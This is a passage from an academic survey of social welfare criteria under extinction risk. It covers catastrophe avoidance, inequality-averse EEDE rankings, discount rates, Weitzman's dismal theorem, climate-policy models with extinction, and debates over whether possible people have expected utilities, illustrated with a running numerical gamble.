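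If the planner knew when the world would end, and every generation before then had the same consumption, there would be no discounting. When the date is unknown, a catastrophe avoider gives extra consumption the most weight in futures that end early, because they contain so little other welfare. The first generation exists in all of these short futures, including those that end before the hundredth generation is born. A lower p makes the short futures less likely, but the first generation keeps its advantage because the value of extra consumption falls in almost the same proportion for both generations.

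A planner who dreads extinction may still discount later consumption. For this planner, the worst outcome is that only a few people ever live and they give up most of their resources for successors who never exist. In this model, saving more does nothing to prevent extinction and makes that outcome worse.

The discount rate ρ depends on u and is higher when people are better off. Bommier and Zuber show that it approaches a constant as the difference between existing and not existing becomes much larger than the difference between a rich life and a poor one. In that limit, the planner discounts future welfare just as a conventional economist would, even though no generation counts for less because of its date. They concede that assuming such a large difference is disputable, since some lives in extreme poverty may be worse than non-existence.

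A planner who favours risk equity discounts at less than p. For example, if p is 0.03 and εu is −0.02, the rate is 1.1%. With the same εu, if p falls below about 0.02, the expected value of a constant path becomes infinite, because very long futures gain value faster than they lose probability, and the formula cannot rank policies. Anyone who believes that extinction risk is low and that humanity could last indefinitely therefore cannot use this version.

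### When policy affects the risk

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, found that a catastrophe avoider would do a lot about climate change, even with a high discount rate. In their model, greenhouse gases raise the probability of an irreversible collapse, and nothing people do beforehand can improve life after it. At its most extreme, the collapse can represent human extinction.

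Bommier and colleagues compared two planners. One uses the conventional sum of utilities with a pure time preference of 1.5% a year, which means discounting welfare simply because it comes later. The other has no time preference but uses the multiplicative formula with a positive ε. The researchers chose ε so that both planners would settle at the same interest rate if emissions did not affect the risk. In that case, the planners' consumption and investment paths were almost identical, and both roughly matched the business-as-usual path in William Nordhaus's DICE model of climate and the economy.

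The two planners chose different policies when emissions could cause a collapse. In the low-risk scenario, tripling the pre-industrial stock of greenhouse gases added 0.01 percentage points to the annual probability of collapse. The conventional planner stayed close to business as usual and never adopted cleaner technology, while the multiplicative planner started using it after 15 periods and kept the stock of greenhouse gases from doubling. When the added risk was 100 times greater, the multiplicative planner immediately gave up about 40% of output to reduce emissions, but the conventional planner still did not change technology in the first years. Switching from the conventional planner to the multiplicative one affected policy about as much as multiplying the risk by 100.

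The contrast is smaller if the conventional planner is less impatient. Bommier and colleagues reduced the rate of pure time preference to 0.1%, as in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and recalibrated ε to match. The two planners then chose similar policies, mainly because the conventional planner's policy changed.

In their formulas, if consumption and the annual risk μ are constant and the two planners have the same discount rate, the multiplicative planner will give up 1 + θ/μ times as much current consumption as the conventional planner for a small reduction in risk, where θ is the conventional planner's time preference. With μ at 0.001 and θ at 0.02, this is 21 times as much. If θ is 0, both give up the same amount, whatever the value of ε. A higher ε gives more weight to avoiding a collapse, but it also gives more weight to current consumption, because the people alive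 now may be among the few who ever live. These two effects cancel. Much of the difference in climate policy therefore comes from the conventional planner's time preference, and a utilitarian who does not discount for time would also choose strict policies.

### Sacrificing the last generation

Fleurbaey's main objection to catastrophe avoidance is that it favours unequal outcomes. In the earlier example with ε at 0.05, the planner most prefers that exactly one of the two generations gets 9. The planner also favours inequality when there is no risk, valuing certain utilities of 8 and 2 at 9.2 but 5 and 5 at only 8.75. The planner may still want to divide consumption fairly evenly if each extra unit of consumption gives people less utility than the last, but has less reason to do so than a utilitarian.

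Bommier and Zuber credit an associate editor with another example, in which a catastrophe avoider would rather sacrifice the last generation for certain than take an even chance that the last two both exist or neither does. Suppose there could be ten generations with a utility of 4 each, and ε is 0.05. The expected number of generations is nine either way, but nine for certain are worth 17.32, while an even chance of ten or eight is worth 17.25.

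One reply is that the sacrificed generation never exists, so nobody suffers from the inequality. This weakens the second example somewhat, but it does not address the choice between (8, 2) and (5, 5), where everyone exists and the planner still prefers the unequal outcome.

Another reply appeals to public opinion. Keeney cites evidence that many people would endorse catastrophe avoidance for risks as large as the end of the world, as Bommier and Zuber note without taking sides. Fleurbaey, who regards the intuition as an illusion, points out that, among hazards with the same expected number of deaths, one that kills everyone or no one has the best chance of killing no one. People who support avoiding catastrophes may not accept everything the formula implies. Someone might want to protect humanity from extinction without thinking that 8 and 2 is a better distribution than 5 and 5.

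Both sides cite Keeney. Bommier and colleagues list him among those who find it more natural to assume catastrophe avoidance, while Fleurbaey cites his warning that catastrophe avoidance concentrates risk on a few people.

### Multiplying utilities without seeking risk

The risk-equity version avoids the objection about inequality but makes the planner accept extinction risks that every later generation would refuse. In their 2013 paper on Robinson and Friday, Fleurbaey and Zuber found a related formula that largely corrects this. It is the multiplicative rule that remains, alongside utilitarianism, when an EEDE evaluator has to ignore the utilities of people who face no risk. The rule ranks prospects by the expected value of

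(1/α)[(αu₁ + β)(αu₂ + β)…(αuₙ + β)]^(1/n),

where α and β are constants and every αu + β is positive. The proof uses the same kind of argument that produced the two-generation formula above. The new element is the nth root. If everyone has the same utility u, the formula reduces to u + β/α, so the evaluator respects people's expected utilities when the whole population shares a risk.

Fleurbaey and Zuber then add a version of the Pigou–Dalton principle for cases where one person is better off than another in every state. The added principle rules out utilitarianism and requires α to be positive, which excludes the formulas that correspond to catastrophe avoidance.

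When α is 0.05 and β is 1, each factor is 1 + 0.05u, as in the risk-equity version with ε at −0.05. Taking the tenth root lowers the cutoff in the running gamble from 0.848 to 0.551, just below the 5/9 that the later generations would accept. Counting ten past generations lowers it further, to 0.530, whatever their utilities were. An EEDE evaluator who uses the square root would also need to know those utilities.

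This independence limits how averse to inequality the evaluator can be. If utilities can be any positive number, the most egalitarian rule left is the geometric mean. This is the EEDE criterion with the logarithm as φ, and it has the same cutoff of 0.518. A stronger aversion to inequality is possible only if utilities stay within a narrow range. For example, the evaluator can be more averse to inequality than someone who uses φ(u) = −1/u only if the highest possible utility is less than about twice the lowest. The running gamble does not meet this condition because its utilities range from 0 to 9.

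The number of unaffected people still matters because it changes n, the size of the population. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that an evaluator who satisfies social expected utility can avoid this dependence by replacing the nth root with a kth root, where k does not depend on n. The evaluator then respects a shared risk when exactly k people take it and everyone else is unaffected.

| Group size k | Cutoff in the running gamble |
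|---|---|
| 1 | 0.848 |
| 2 | 0.706 |
| 5 | 0.592 |
| 9 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.551 |

The first row is Bommier and Zuber's risk-equity formula, which ranks a risk that one person takes alone as that person would. With k at 9, the evaluator accepts the gamble in the running example exactly when the nine later generations would. But no single k produces this match for groups of every size. If there were 100 later generations instead of nine, an evaluator with k at 9 would accept a 0.892 probability of extinction, although each of those generations would still refuse anything above 0.556.

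## Comparing outcomes in which different numbers of people live

Most of the cutoffs so far depend on treating each missing generation as a person with a utility of 0. Without this placeholder, only one person ever lives in the extinction outcome, with a utility of 4.

| Outcome | People who ever live | Total utility | Average utility | EDE, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 10 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
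| Survival | 10 | 85 | 8.5 | 8.41 |
| Extinction | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

To compare these outcomes, an evaluator needs a view about how the number of people matters, which is the subject of population ethics.

### Total, average and critical-level views

*Total utilitarians* add up the utilities of everyone who ever lives. Their cutoff is still 5/9, because a person who never lives adds nothing to the total, just like a person at 0. The best-known objection is that this view implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives. On the gamble's scale, 100 people at 0.5 have a higher total than ten people at 4.

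*Average utilitarians* avoid this conclusion by dividing the total by the number of people. They take the gamble at any q below 1, since the average after extinction is 4, the same as on the safe path. One problem with their view is that if everyone alive has a utility of −5, adding someone with a miserable life at −3 counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

*Critical-level utilitarians* subtract a fixed amount c from each person's utility before adding up. An extra life improves the outcome only if its utility is above c. The gamble is then acceptable if

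(1 − q)(85 − 10c) + q(4 − c) ≥ 10(4 − c), so q ≤ 5/(9 − c).

With c at 2, the cutoff is 0.714. With c at 4, it is 1, because lives at 4 then contribute nothing and the safe path has no value. So a higher standard for new lives makes the evaluator more willing to risk extinction. It also leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Very Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 2, ten people at −3 score −50 and 100 people at 1 score −100, so the evaluator prefers ten terrible lives to 100 lives worth living.

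### A criterion that depends on population size

Fleurbaey and Zuber extend the EEDE criterion to populations of different sizes. If n people ever live and e is the equally distributed equivalent of their utilities, the value of the outcome is

V = α(n) × e + β(n),

and the evaluator ranks prospects by the expected value of V. The numbers α(n) must be positive, but β(n) can be anything. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that a ranking must take this form, with a strictly concave φ, if it satisfies social expected utility, Pareto for no risk, Pareto for equal risk, an anonymous version of Pigou–Dalton, and independence of the unconcerned in riskless cases.

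If α(n) = n and β(n) = 0, the safe path is worth 40, survival 84.1 and extinction 4. The cutoff is 44.1/80.1, or about 0.551, which is close to the total utilitarian's. If α(n) = 1 and β(n) = 0, V equals e. The three outcomes are worth 4, 8.41 and 4, and the evaluator accepts every q because the average leaves out the generations that never live.

The axioms allow such different answers because Pareto for equal risk now applies only when the same people exist in every state. In the fixed-population model, it connected the evaluator's attitude to extinction with people's own attitudes to risk. Here it determines how to trade off outcomes in which ten people live, and how to trade off outcomes in which one person lives, but not how to compare the ten-person outcomes with the one-person outcomes.

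One number is enough to connect them for this gamble. Let x be the utility at which ten equal lives would be exactly as good as the present generation's single life at 4. The cutoff is then

q = 4.41 / (8.41 − x).

The value of x is 0.4 if α(n) = n and 4 if α(n) = 1. The choice of β(n) can give x any value. Suppose α(n) = 1 but β(10) exceeds β(1) by 5, so the evaluator values having ten people rather than one for its own sake. Then x is −1 and the cutoff falls to 0.469.

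### Extinction and equality

Equality between the lives people actually live gives no reason to avoid extinction. The extinction outcome is perfectly equal because it contains only one person. The survival outcome is unequal, which lowers its EDE from 8.5 to 8.41.

The maximin verdict depends on whether non-existence is given a utility of 0. When it was, an evaluator who maximised the expected value of the lowest utility refused the gamble at any positive q, because people who would never exist counted as the worst off. When only people who exist are counted, the lowest utility is 4 on the safe path, after survival and after extinction, so the same evaluator is indifferent at every q.

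The ex post sum of square roots still has a cutoff of 1/3, because the square root of 0 is 0, so the missing people add nothing whether they are counted at 0 or left out. But the cutoff depends on the critical level, c. If each person contributes √u − √c instead of √u, the cutoff is 0.5 when c is 1, and the evaluator accepts every q when c is 4.

The placeholder also implied a view about population size. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that if an EEDE evaluator is averse to inequality, the critical level can be independent of how well off everyone else is only if utility has a lowest or highest possible value and the critical level equals that value. If it is the highest, adding people never improves an outcome. If it is the lowest, adding anyone above it always improves the outcome. When the lowest utility is negative, this includes people with lives not worth living.

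With square roots and a lowest utility of 0, the evaluator adds the square roots of everyone's utilities and squares the sum, which is the same as setting α(n) at n². The three outcomes are worth 400, 841 and 4, and the cutoff is 0.527, the same as the EEDE cutoff when non-existence is scored at 0. This evaluator favours larger populations more strongly than total utilitarianism does. It prefers 100 people at 0.05 (total utility 5) to ten people at 4 (total utility 40).

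Fleurbaey and Zuber favour a critical level that rises with the welfare of the existing population. They add the condition that, when everyone is equally well off, one more person at the same level improves the outcome if that level is at least some c₀ and makes it worse otherwise. The value of an outcome is then

V = α(n) × (e − c₀),

where α(n) rises with n but less than proportionally. Such an evaluator avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if α(n) has a ceiling, and the Very Sadistic Conclusion only if c₀ is 0. One function that meets both conditions is n/(n + 10), which never exceeds 1.

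The next table compares these criteria, with c₀ = 0 for the EDE versions. The critical level is for a tenth person who joins nine people at 4. The last column adds the ten past generations at 1 from the earlier example.

| Criterion | Critical level | Cutoff | Cutoff with ten past generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 0 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Critical-level utilitarian, c = 2 | 2 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
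| Average utilitarian | 4 | every q | 0.647 |
| EDE, α(n) = n² | 0 | 0.527 | 0.451 |
| EDE, α(n) = n | 0.95 | 0.551 | 0.493 |
| EDE, α(n) = √n | 2.19 | 0.617 | 0.532 |
| EDE, α(n) = n/(n + 10) | 2.15 | 0.574 | 0.541 |
| EDE, α(n) = 1 | 4 | every q | 0.594 |

Raising c₀ also makes the evaluator more tolerant. With α(n) = √n, raising c₀ to 2 increases the cutoff without past generations from 0.617 to 0.763.

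Indifference to extinction under averaging depends on who else is counted. If the past was poor, extinction lowers the average because poor ancestors then make up a larger share of everyone who ever lived. If the ten past generations had 9 each instead of 1, an average utilitarian would prefer certain extinction to the safe path, because the average would be 8.55 with extinction and 6.5 on the safe path. This is a strong reason not to use an average, with or without inequality aversion, to decide whether humanity should continue.

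### New terms in the Ramsey formula

Many policies change how well later generations live without changing whether they exist. Economists usually discount the benefits of such policies with the Ramsey formula,

r = δ + ηg,

where r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the discount rate on utility, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The result matters a great deal over long periods. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that a billion dollars in 100 years is worth 370 million today if r is 1%, but only 7.6 million if r is 5%.

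To see how their criterion changes the formula, suppose that person i invests a small amount today for the benefit of person j, who may live t periods later. The discount rate ρ is the sure return at which the investment leaves expected social value unchanged:

(1 + ρ)ᵗ = u′(cᵢ)E[Vᵢ] / E[u′(cⱼ)Vⱼ].

Here u′(c) is the utility from a little extra consumption, and Vᵢ is the social value of a little extra utility for person i. In states where j does not exist, Vⱼ is 0. For a utilitarian, V is 1 for everyone who exists, which gives back the Ramsey formula with δ as the risk of extinction. Differentiating Fleurbaey and Zuber's criterion gives

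Vᵢ = φ′(uᵢ) × [α(n)/n] × [1/φ′(e)].

The value of helping someone therefore depends on their own utility, the number of people who ever live, and how well off the whole population is. The last step, separating the averages of these factors from the correlations between them, adds three elements to the discount rate: population size, relative priority and covariance.

For example, suppose q is 0.5 and α(n) = √n in the running gamble. The table shows how much a small gain in utility for one later generation is worth compared with the same gain for the present one.

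| Element | Reason | Multiplies the value by |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The later generation exists only half the time | 0.50 |
| Relative priority: own utility | It has 9 if it exists, compared with 4 | 0.67 |
| Relative priority: overall welfare | It exists only in the state with the higher EDE | 1.18 |
| Population size | It exists only in the state with ten people | 0.48 |
| Covariance | The small population is also the one with the lower EDE | 1.11 |
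| All together | | 0.21 |

A utilitarian would apply only the 0.50. The population element lowers the value most because α(n)/n, the weight on each person, falls as the population grows. The present generation also exists in the short future, where it is the whole population. Bommier and Zuber's catastrophe avoider discounts later utility for a similar reason.

Fleurbaey and Zuber's own example isolates the population element. They assume that the world faces the same risk of ending in every period, that the number of people who have ever lived grows at a rate m for as long as the world lasts, and that α(n) = n^κ, with κ between 0 and 1. Because the risk is constant, the future looks the same from period t as from today, except that the population is larger by a factor of (1 + m)ᵗ. The risk therefore cancels, and the population element adds

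(1 − κ) × ln(1 + m)

to the discount rate. If κ is 0.5 and m is 1% a year, it adds about 0.5 percentage points, which reduces the present value of a benefit in 100 years by 39%.

Relative priority usually raises the discount rate further when later people are certain to be richer. If u(c) is proportional to c^(1 − η) and φ(u) to u^(1 − ε), with η and ε between 0 and 1, the growth term increases from ηg to [η + ε(1 − η)]g. If η and ε are both 0.5 and the growth rate g is 2%, the term increases from 1% to 1.5%. If growth is uncertain, more inequality aversion can raise or lower the discount rate.

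The function β(n) does not appear in these formulas because a small gain to someone does not change how many people live. For the same reason, the critical level has no effect on a critical-level utilitarian's discount rate, as Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) note in *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*. In the running gamble, evaluators with c = 0 and c = 2 discount later benefits identically, but the first accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.556 and the second accepts up to 0.714. We therefore cannot infer how much someone would do to prevent extinction from their discount rate alone.

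### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman argued in 2009 that catastrophic risk can make the discount rate fall towards −100%, which would give future consumption absolute priority. His "dismal theorem" assumes a fat tail, meaning that the probability of growth rates declines slowly as the rates get worse. It also assumes that extra consumption is worth more and more as people approach destitution. Under these assumptions, the expected value of extra future consumption is infinite.

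Fleurbaey and Zuber show that this result does not require a fat tail. A utilitarian reaches it if there is any positive probability that future people will be at subsistence level and extra consumption has infinite value at that level. They consider the assumption of infinite value the weak point. If that value is finite, so is the discount rate. They also cite Thomas Schelling's argument that if possible future poverty justifies priority, people who are certainly poor today have a stronger claim to it.

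Inequality aversion can restore the dismal result. If the EDE is almost the same in every state, the discount rate can fall to −100% when φ gives absolute priority to the worst off, even if their extra consumption has a finite value in utility. But in a catastrophe that impoverishes everyone, the EDE also falls, and Fleurbaey and Zuber find that this can reverse Weitzman's conclusion.

In their example, the population is fixed, φ is the logarithm, u(c) = c^(1 − η), and consumption grows or shrinks at an unknown constant rate g over T generations. The discount rate for a benefit t generations from now satisfies

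(1 + ρ)ᵗ = E[exp(kg)] / E[exp((k − t)g)], where k = (T + 1)(1 − η)/2.

When k is greater than t, a very negative g makes both exponentials close to 0, so catastrophic states hardly affect the result. If η is 0.5, this is true for anyone born in roughly the first quarter of the horizon.

Suppose the horizon is about 100 generations, so k is 25, and the benefit comes after ten generations. Growth is equally likely to be 2% per generation or steeply negative.

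| Growth if things go badly | Utilitarian discount rate | EDE discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | −5.8% | 1.7% |
| −50% | −17.1% | 2.0% |

As the bad case gets worse, the utilitarian gives future consumption more weight, while the EDE evaluator's discount rate approaches the growth rate of the good case. In the bad case, helping someone born after ten generations does little for society as a whole, because that person is rich compared with the much later people whose poverty determines the EDE.

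Fleurbaey and Zuber admit that it may seem disturbing to favour states in which the population is relatively well off. They reply that this happens when an evaluator compares helping a poor person whose fortunes rise and fall with society's to helping another whose fortunes move in the opposite direction. Flood protection helps many badly off people when conditions are bad, so it may still be worth more than a transport project that is useful in good conditions. This argument is a reasonable defence of climate policy, but it does not remove the odd result in their own example, where everyone is poor together.

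The dismal theorem concerns the value of extra consumption to people who are alive and destitute, so neither side of this dispute addresses extinction. When the danger is extinction, the question is how much to pay to keep later generations in existence.

### A climate model with extinction

Fleurbaey and Zuber worked on this question with Aurélie Méjean and Antonin Pottier. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, compare climate policies that affect both consumption and the probability of extinction. They use expected utilitarian criteria, not the EDE criterion. If N people ever live, the value of the outcome is

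N^w × the average of [u(c) − u(c̄)],

where c̄ is a threshold level of consumption. The population weight w runs from 0, which is average utilitarianism, to 1, which is total utilitarianism with a critical level at c̄. The parameter η, which they vary from 0.5 to 5, measures how concave u is in consumption. They call it inequality aversion, but in a utilitarian formula it also determines attitudes to risk. They do not discount welfare for time itself.

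The researchers start with a 0.001 chance of extinction a year, a figure from the Stern review. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 90%. The annual chance of extinction rises linearly once warming passes 1 °C, and the researchers vary the increase per degree from 0 to 0.01. If warming stayed at 2 °C for a century, an increase of 0.001 per degree would reduce the chance of survival to 82%, and 0.01 would reduce it to 33%. They assume that the risk kills either everyone or no one, and that everyone alive at the same time consumes the same amount.

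The researchers compare three policies: business as usual, cutting emissions enough to limit warming to 3 °C, and cutting them enough to limit it to 2 °C. They calculate welfare over about 10,000 years because a shorter horizon would leave out much of the benefit of surviving. The table shows which policy ranks highest when climate change also damages the economy.

| Extra annual risk per °C | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
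|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 °C for η up to 1; 3 °C for 1.5 to 2.5; business as usual from 3 | the same | the same |
| 0.000001 | the same as with no extra risk | 2 °C for η up to 1; 3 °C for 1.5 to 2.5; 2 °C from 3 | 2 °C |
| 0.00001 | 2 °C for η up to 1.5; 3 °C from 2 | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

A higher population weight supports stricter policy, since more people are likely to live if emissions are lower. But even average utilitarians choose the 2 °C policy once the extra risk reaches 0.0001 per degree. This result differs from the running gamble because later generations in the climate model are richer than the present one, so a longer future raises the average. If the safe path in the gamble gave the later generations 6 instead of 4, extinction would lower the average from 5.8 to 4, and the cutoff would be 0.6 for the average utilitarian and 1/3 for the total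 utilitarian.

Without extra extinction risk, greater inequality aversion (a higher η) favours weaker policy, because it puts more weight on sparing the present generation, which is poorer than its descendants. With extinction risk and any substantial weight on population, very high values of η favour strict policy again. Méjean and colleagues explain that as η rises, the benefit of avoiding extinction and the cost of doing so both fall, but the benefit falls faster than the cost at first and more slowly later.

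The cost shrinks because, when u is very concave, it matters less how far someone's consumption is above the threshold. With c̄ at 1, cutting consumption from 10 to 9 removes 2.5% of the value of a life if η is 1.5, but only 0.24% if η is 3. At high values of η, it matters mainly that people live above the threshold at all.

In a follow-up, *When opposites attract*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues looked for the best of 250 carbon budgets between 400 and 5,800 billion tonnes of CO₂. They found that an extra annual risk of only one in ten million per degree reduced the best budget from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes when η was 2.5 and w was 0.5. With an extra risk of 0.001 to 0.01, the smallest budget was best for every combination of η and w they tried. At 0.1 per degree, they found a "doom effect", in which extinction was so likely that the best policy was to emit more and consume now. The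 published version, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), considers a sharp decline in population and consumption per head, and again finds that strict policies are best whether inequality aversion is low or high.

The probabilities are the weakest part of these models. There are no data for estimating how warming affects extinction risk, and the researchers describe their calibration as illustrative. At the low end of their range, a permanent difference of 2 °C would change an expected future of about 1,000 years by only 0.2 years. The models are better evidence about how ethical parameters interact than about which carbon budget to choose. They also cannot be used to work out what an ex post egalitarian would do, because the same parameter, η, sets the aversion to both inequality and risk. Méjean and colleagues suggest separating the two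 in later work.

### The case for adding up

Zuber has also helped build the case against criteria like the one he developed with Fleurbaey. Spears and Zuber (2022), in *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population*, give three sets of axioms that lead to an additive criterion when both the number of people and their welfare are uncertain. The new axiom in the first set is that if one possible person is more likely to exist than another, it is better for the likelier person to have the higher utility if they exist. Together with basic axioms, this is equivalent to ranking prospects by the expected value of a sum over everyone who exists, with a fixed critical level.

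The axiom is attractive, but EDE criteria violate it. Suppose that with probability p, person A exists alongside nine others whose lives are each at 4. Otherwise, person B exists alone. The evaluator can give either A or B a life at 9 if they exist, and the other a life at 4. The table shows how high p must be before the evaluator gives A the better life.

| Criterion | A gets the better life if p is above |
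|---|---|
| Any additive criterion | 0.5 |
| EDE, α(n) = n | 0.549 |
| EDE, α(n) = √n | 0.794 |
| EDE, α(n) = 1 | 0.924 |

An egalitarian can defend the 0.549. Giving A the better life makes A better off than nine other people, whereas giving it to B creates no inequality because B is the only person. A requirement based only on each person's chance of existing can't account for this difference. The 0.924 is much harder to defend, because it results mainly from averaging: a gain to one of ten people raises the average less than the same gain to the only person.

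Spears and Zuber use "utilitarian" for any additive criterion, including one that applies φ to each person's utility before adding. Their first result therefore permits both the ex post prioritarian's cutoff of 1/3 and the total utilitarian's cutoff of 5/9, but it excludes the EDE evaluator's way of respecting shared risks.

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, go further and derive the expected total of utilities, and therefore a cutoff of 5/9. They combine two weak dominance principles, one for states of the world and one for individuals, with other axioms. They derive social expected utility from statewise dominance and their other premises rather than assuming it. Fleurbaey also starts from statewise dominance, so an EDE evaluator who rejects their conclusion must reject one of the other premises.

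Fleurbaey and Zuber reject separability when there is risk, because whether one person's good luck increases inequality depends on when other people are lucky. The additive views also lead to either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Very Sadistic Conclusion, depending on the critical level.

These problems have led some theorists to conclude that there may be no fact about which of two populations is better. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, show that an additive criterion is still possible when the evaluator's ranking can have gaps. If such a ranking satisfies the independence axiom, a principle similar to ex ante Pareto and some basic axioms, it must use a set of critical levels. One prospect is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the set. For an evaluator who adds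 up plain utilities and considers every critical level from 0 to 2 reasonable, the running gamble is better than the safe path if q is below 0.556 and worse if q is above 0.714. Between these values, neither option is better, and they are not equally good.

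## Whether people who may never exist have expected utilities

The ex ante evaluator accepts the gamble when the probability of extinction, q, is at most 5/9, because each later generation's expected utility is 9(1 − q). This calculation assigns a generation a utility of 9 if it exists and 0 if it never does. It is not obvious that people can have any utility, even 0, in a state where they never exist.

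John Broome argues that people who may never exist cannot have expected utilities. If a good life were better for someone than never existing, then never existing would be worse for them, but nothing can be better or worse for a person who never exists. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that the first comparison does not imply the second. For one state to be better for a person than another, both states and the person have to exist. States are abstract, so they exist even if they never come about, but people who are never born do not. Living can therefore be better than never existing for someone who is alive, although if they had never been born, there would have been no one for whom the comparison held. In *On the social and personal value of existence*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2014) go further and argue that never existing would have been worse for such a person.

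### When the policy affects who is born

Even if non-existence can be assigned a utility, ex ante Pareto applies only when the same people appear in both prospects. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, point out that climate policies affect decisions about having children, so different policies lead to different people being born. One could match the people in two futures by order of birth, but this would compare different people. If the nine people who would live at 4 on the safe path are not the nine who would live at 9 after the gamble, ex ante Pareto cannot rank the two options, because the gamble prevents the first nine from existing and gives the second nine a chance to exist.

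The ex ante formula can still rank the options if the evaluator includes all eighteen possible people and assigns them a utility of 0 in outcomes where they never exist. Nine of them then have an expected utility of 0 under each option, so the cutoff remains 5/9.

The cutoff changes if chance also affects who is born. Suppose the safe path always leads to the same nine people, but after the gamble a coin toss decides which of two groups of nine will live if humanity survives. Each of these eighteen people expects 4.5(1 − q). An evaluator who adds square roots accepts if

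18√(4.5(1 − q)) ≥ 9√4, so q ≤ 7/9, or about 0.778.

With ten equally likely groups, the cutoff is 0.956. The gamble still results in either nine lives at 9 or none, but dividing the chance of living among more people raises the sum of square roots. The effect cancels out if births are equally random under both options. Otherwise, the acceptable risk of extinction depends on how much each policy reshuffles births, a factor that seems irrelevant.

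### Claims to a good life and claims to exist

In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016) ask how to choose when a fixed number of people will exist but their identities are uncertain. In their main example, either Ann or Bob will exist, with equal probability.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | Ann at 60 | Bob at 60 |
| Prospect B | Ann at 40 | Bob at 80 |

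Suppose either Ann or Bob will exist, with equal probability. Under option A, whichever of them exists has a utility of 60. Under option B, Ann would have 40 and Bob would have 80. Prioritarians think A is better, because raising Ann from 40 to 60 matters more than raising Bob from 60 to 80. A utilitarian is indifferent, and an ordinary egalitarian has no inequality to object to, since only one of the two will ever live. Scoring non-existence at 0 would support A, because Ann and Bob would then have expected utilities of 30 each under A, compared with 20 and 40 under B.

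Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey nevertheless reject this way of supporting A because of what it implies about Jane and Kathy, only one of whom will exist. The evaluator chooses the probabilities. Suppose Jane would have a utility of 77 and Kathy 70. An evaluator who adds the square roots of their expected utilities gives Jane a 52% chance of existing and Kathy 48%. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think it would clearly be better to ensure that Jane is born. Kathy could complain that she had been denied a fair chance if she were alive with a utility of 0, but she is not wronged if she never exists.

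One proposal is to consider only the people who exist in each outcome. A person's share of the score is the utility they end up with plus a concave function of their *conditional expected utility*, their average utility across the states in which they exist. If that function is the square root, A scores 67.75 and B 67.63. If Ann were the one who existed in both of B's outcomes, B would score the same as A, and any increase in her 80 would make B better. The formula can therefore permit a risk when the same person faces both the gain and the loss, but reject it when one person would get the gain and another would bear the loss.

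In the running gamble, the later generations' conditional expected utility is 9 whatever q is, because conditioning on their existence removes the risk of extinction. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey limit their view to a fixed number of people, so it does not cover the gamble, and an evaluator who wants to assess it must decide how to count people. If the evaluator adds up the shares of everyone who exists, each later person contributes 9 + √9 = 12 after survival and 4 + √4 = 6 on the safe path, so the cutoff is 0.5. If the evaluator averages the shares instead, extinction is as good as the safe path and every q is acceptable.

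Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, objects that the proposal can favour an option that is worse in every state. A doctor's patient has a 55% chance of having a rare condition. If she has it, she will have a daughter, Cat, whose utility will be 1. If she does not, she will have a son, Dan, whose utility will be 81. The doctor can intervene so that Cat is born in either case, but this reduces the child's utility by 1. Using square roots, Nebel calculates a score of 41.6 for doing nothing and 42 for intervening. Intervening scores higher because Cat would have a conditional expected utility of 36, which counts in her favour even if she ends up with 0.

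Voorhoeve (2021), in *Equality for Prospective People*, replies that an outcome's value depends partly on the prospects people had, as Broome says in defence of Diamond's coin. Intervening can then lead to the better outcome even if the patient has the condition, so it need not violate dominance. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because an unrealised chance is not worth having at the expense of a worse life. If someone had secretly bought you losing lottery tickets, your life would be no better. The reply avoids a formal contradiction, but it implies that an outcome can be better even though the only person whose life differs is worse off.

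Voorhoeve also revises the earlier view, and now thinks that inequality between the conditional prospects of possible people is unfair in itself, even if only one of them will live, though it matters less when one of them is very unlikely to exist. He still denies that anyone has a claim to a higher chance of existing. In his test case, either Fred or George will be born, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Society can give whichever of them is born a life at 60, or it can improve Fred's life at George's expense while keeping the expected total constant. An ex ante evaluator who scores non-existence at 0 would give Fred 90 and George 45 to make up for Fred's lower chance of being born. Voorhoeve thinks each should get 60 if born. His judgment also counts against the ex ante planner who left extra cake for a generation because it might not exist.

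If nobody has a claim to exist, individual complaints provide little protection against extinction. Under Nebel's alternative to the egalitarian view, people can complain only if they exist, could have fared better in the state that occurred, and did not get the option with the highest conditional expected utility for them. In the running example, nobody could complain about taking the gamble, because the present generation has 4 either way, the survivors have 9, and the others never exist. But if the same nine people would live under both options, they could complain about the safe path whenever the gamble would have ended in survival. An evaluator who wanted only to minimise such complaints would accept the gamble at every q below 1.

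The case against extinction must then rest on the value of there being people with good lives. Gustafsson and colleagues' argument for the 5/9 cutoff is compatible with this, because they apply their dominance principle for individuals only to lives that are certain to exist. The principle therefore never compares a life with non-existence.

### Three kinds of risk

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, consider uncertainty about what future people will get, whether they will exist and what they will prefer. They show that no social ranking can meet minimal requirements of fairness, social rationality and respect for people's ex ante preferences.

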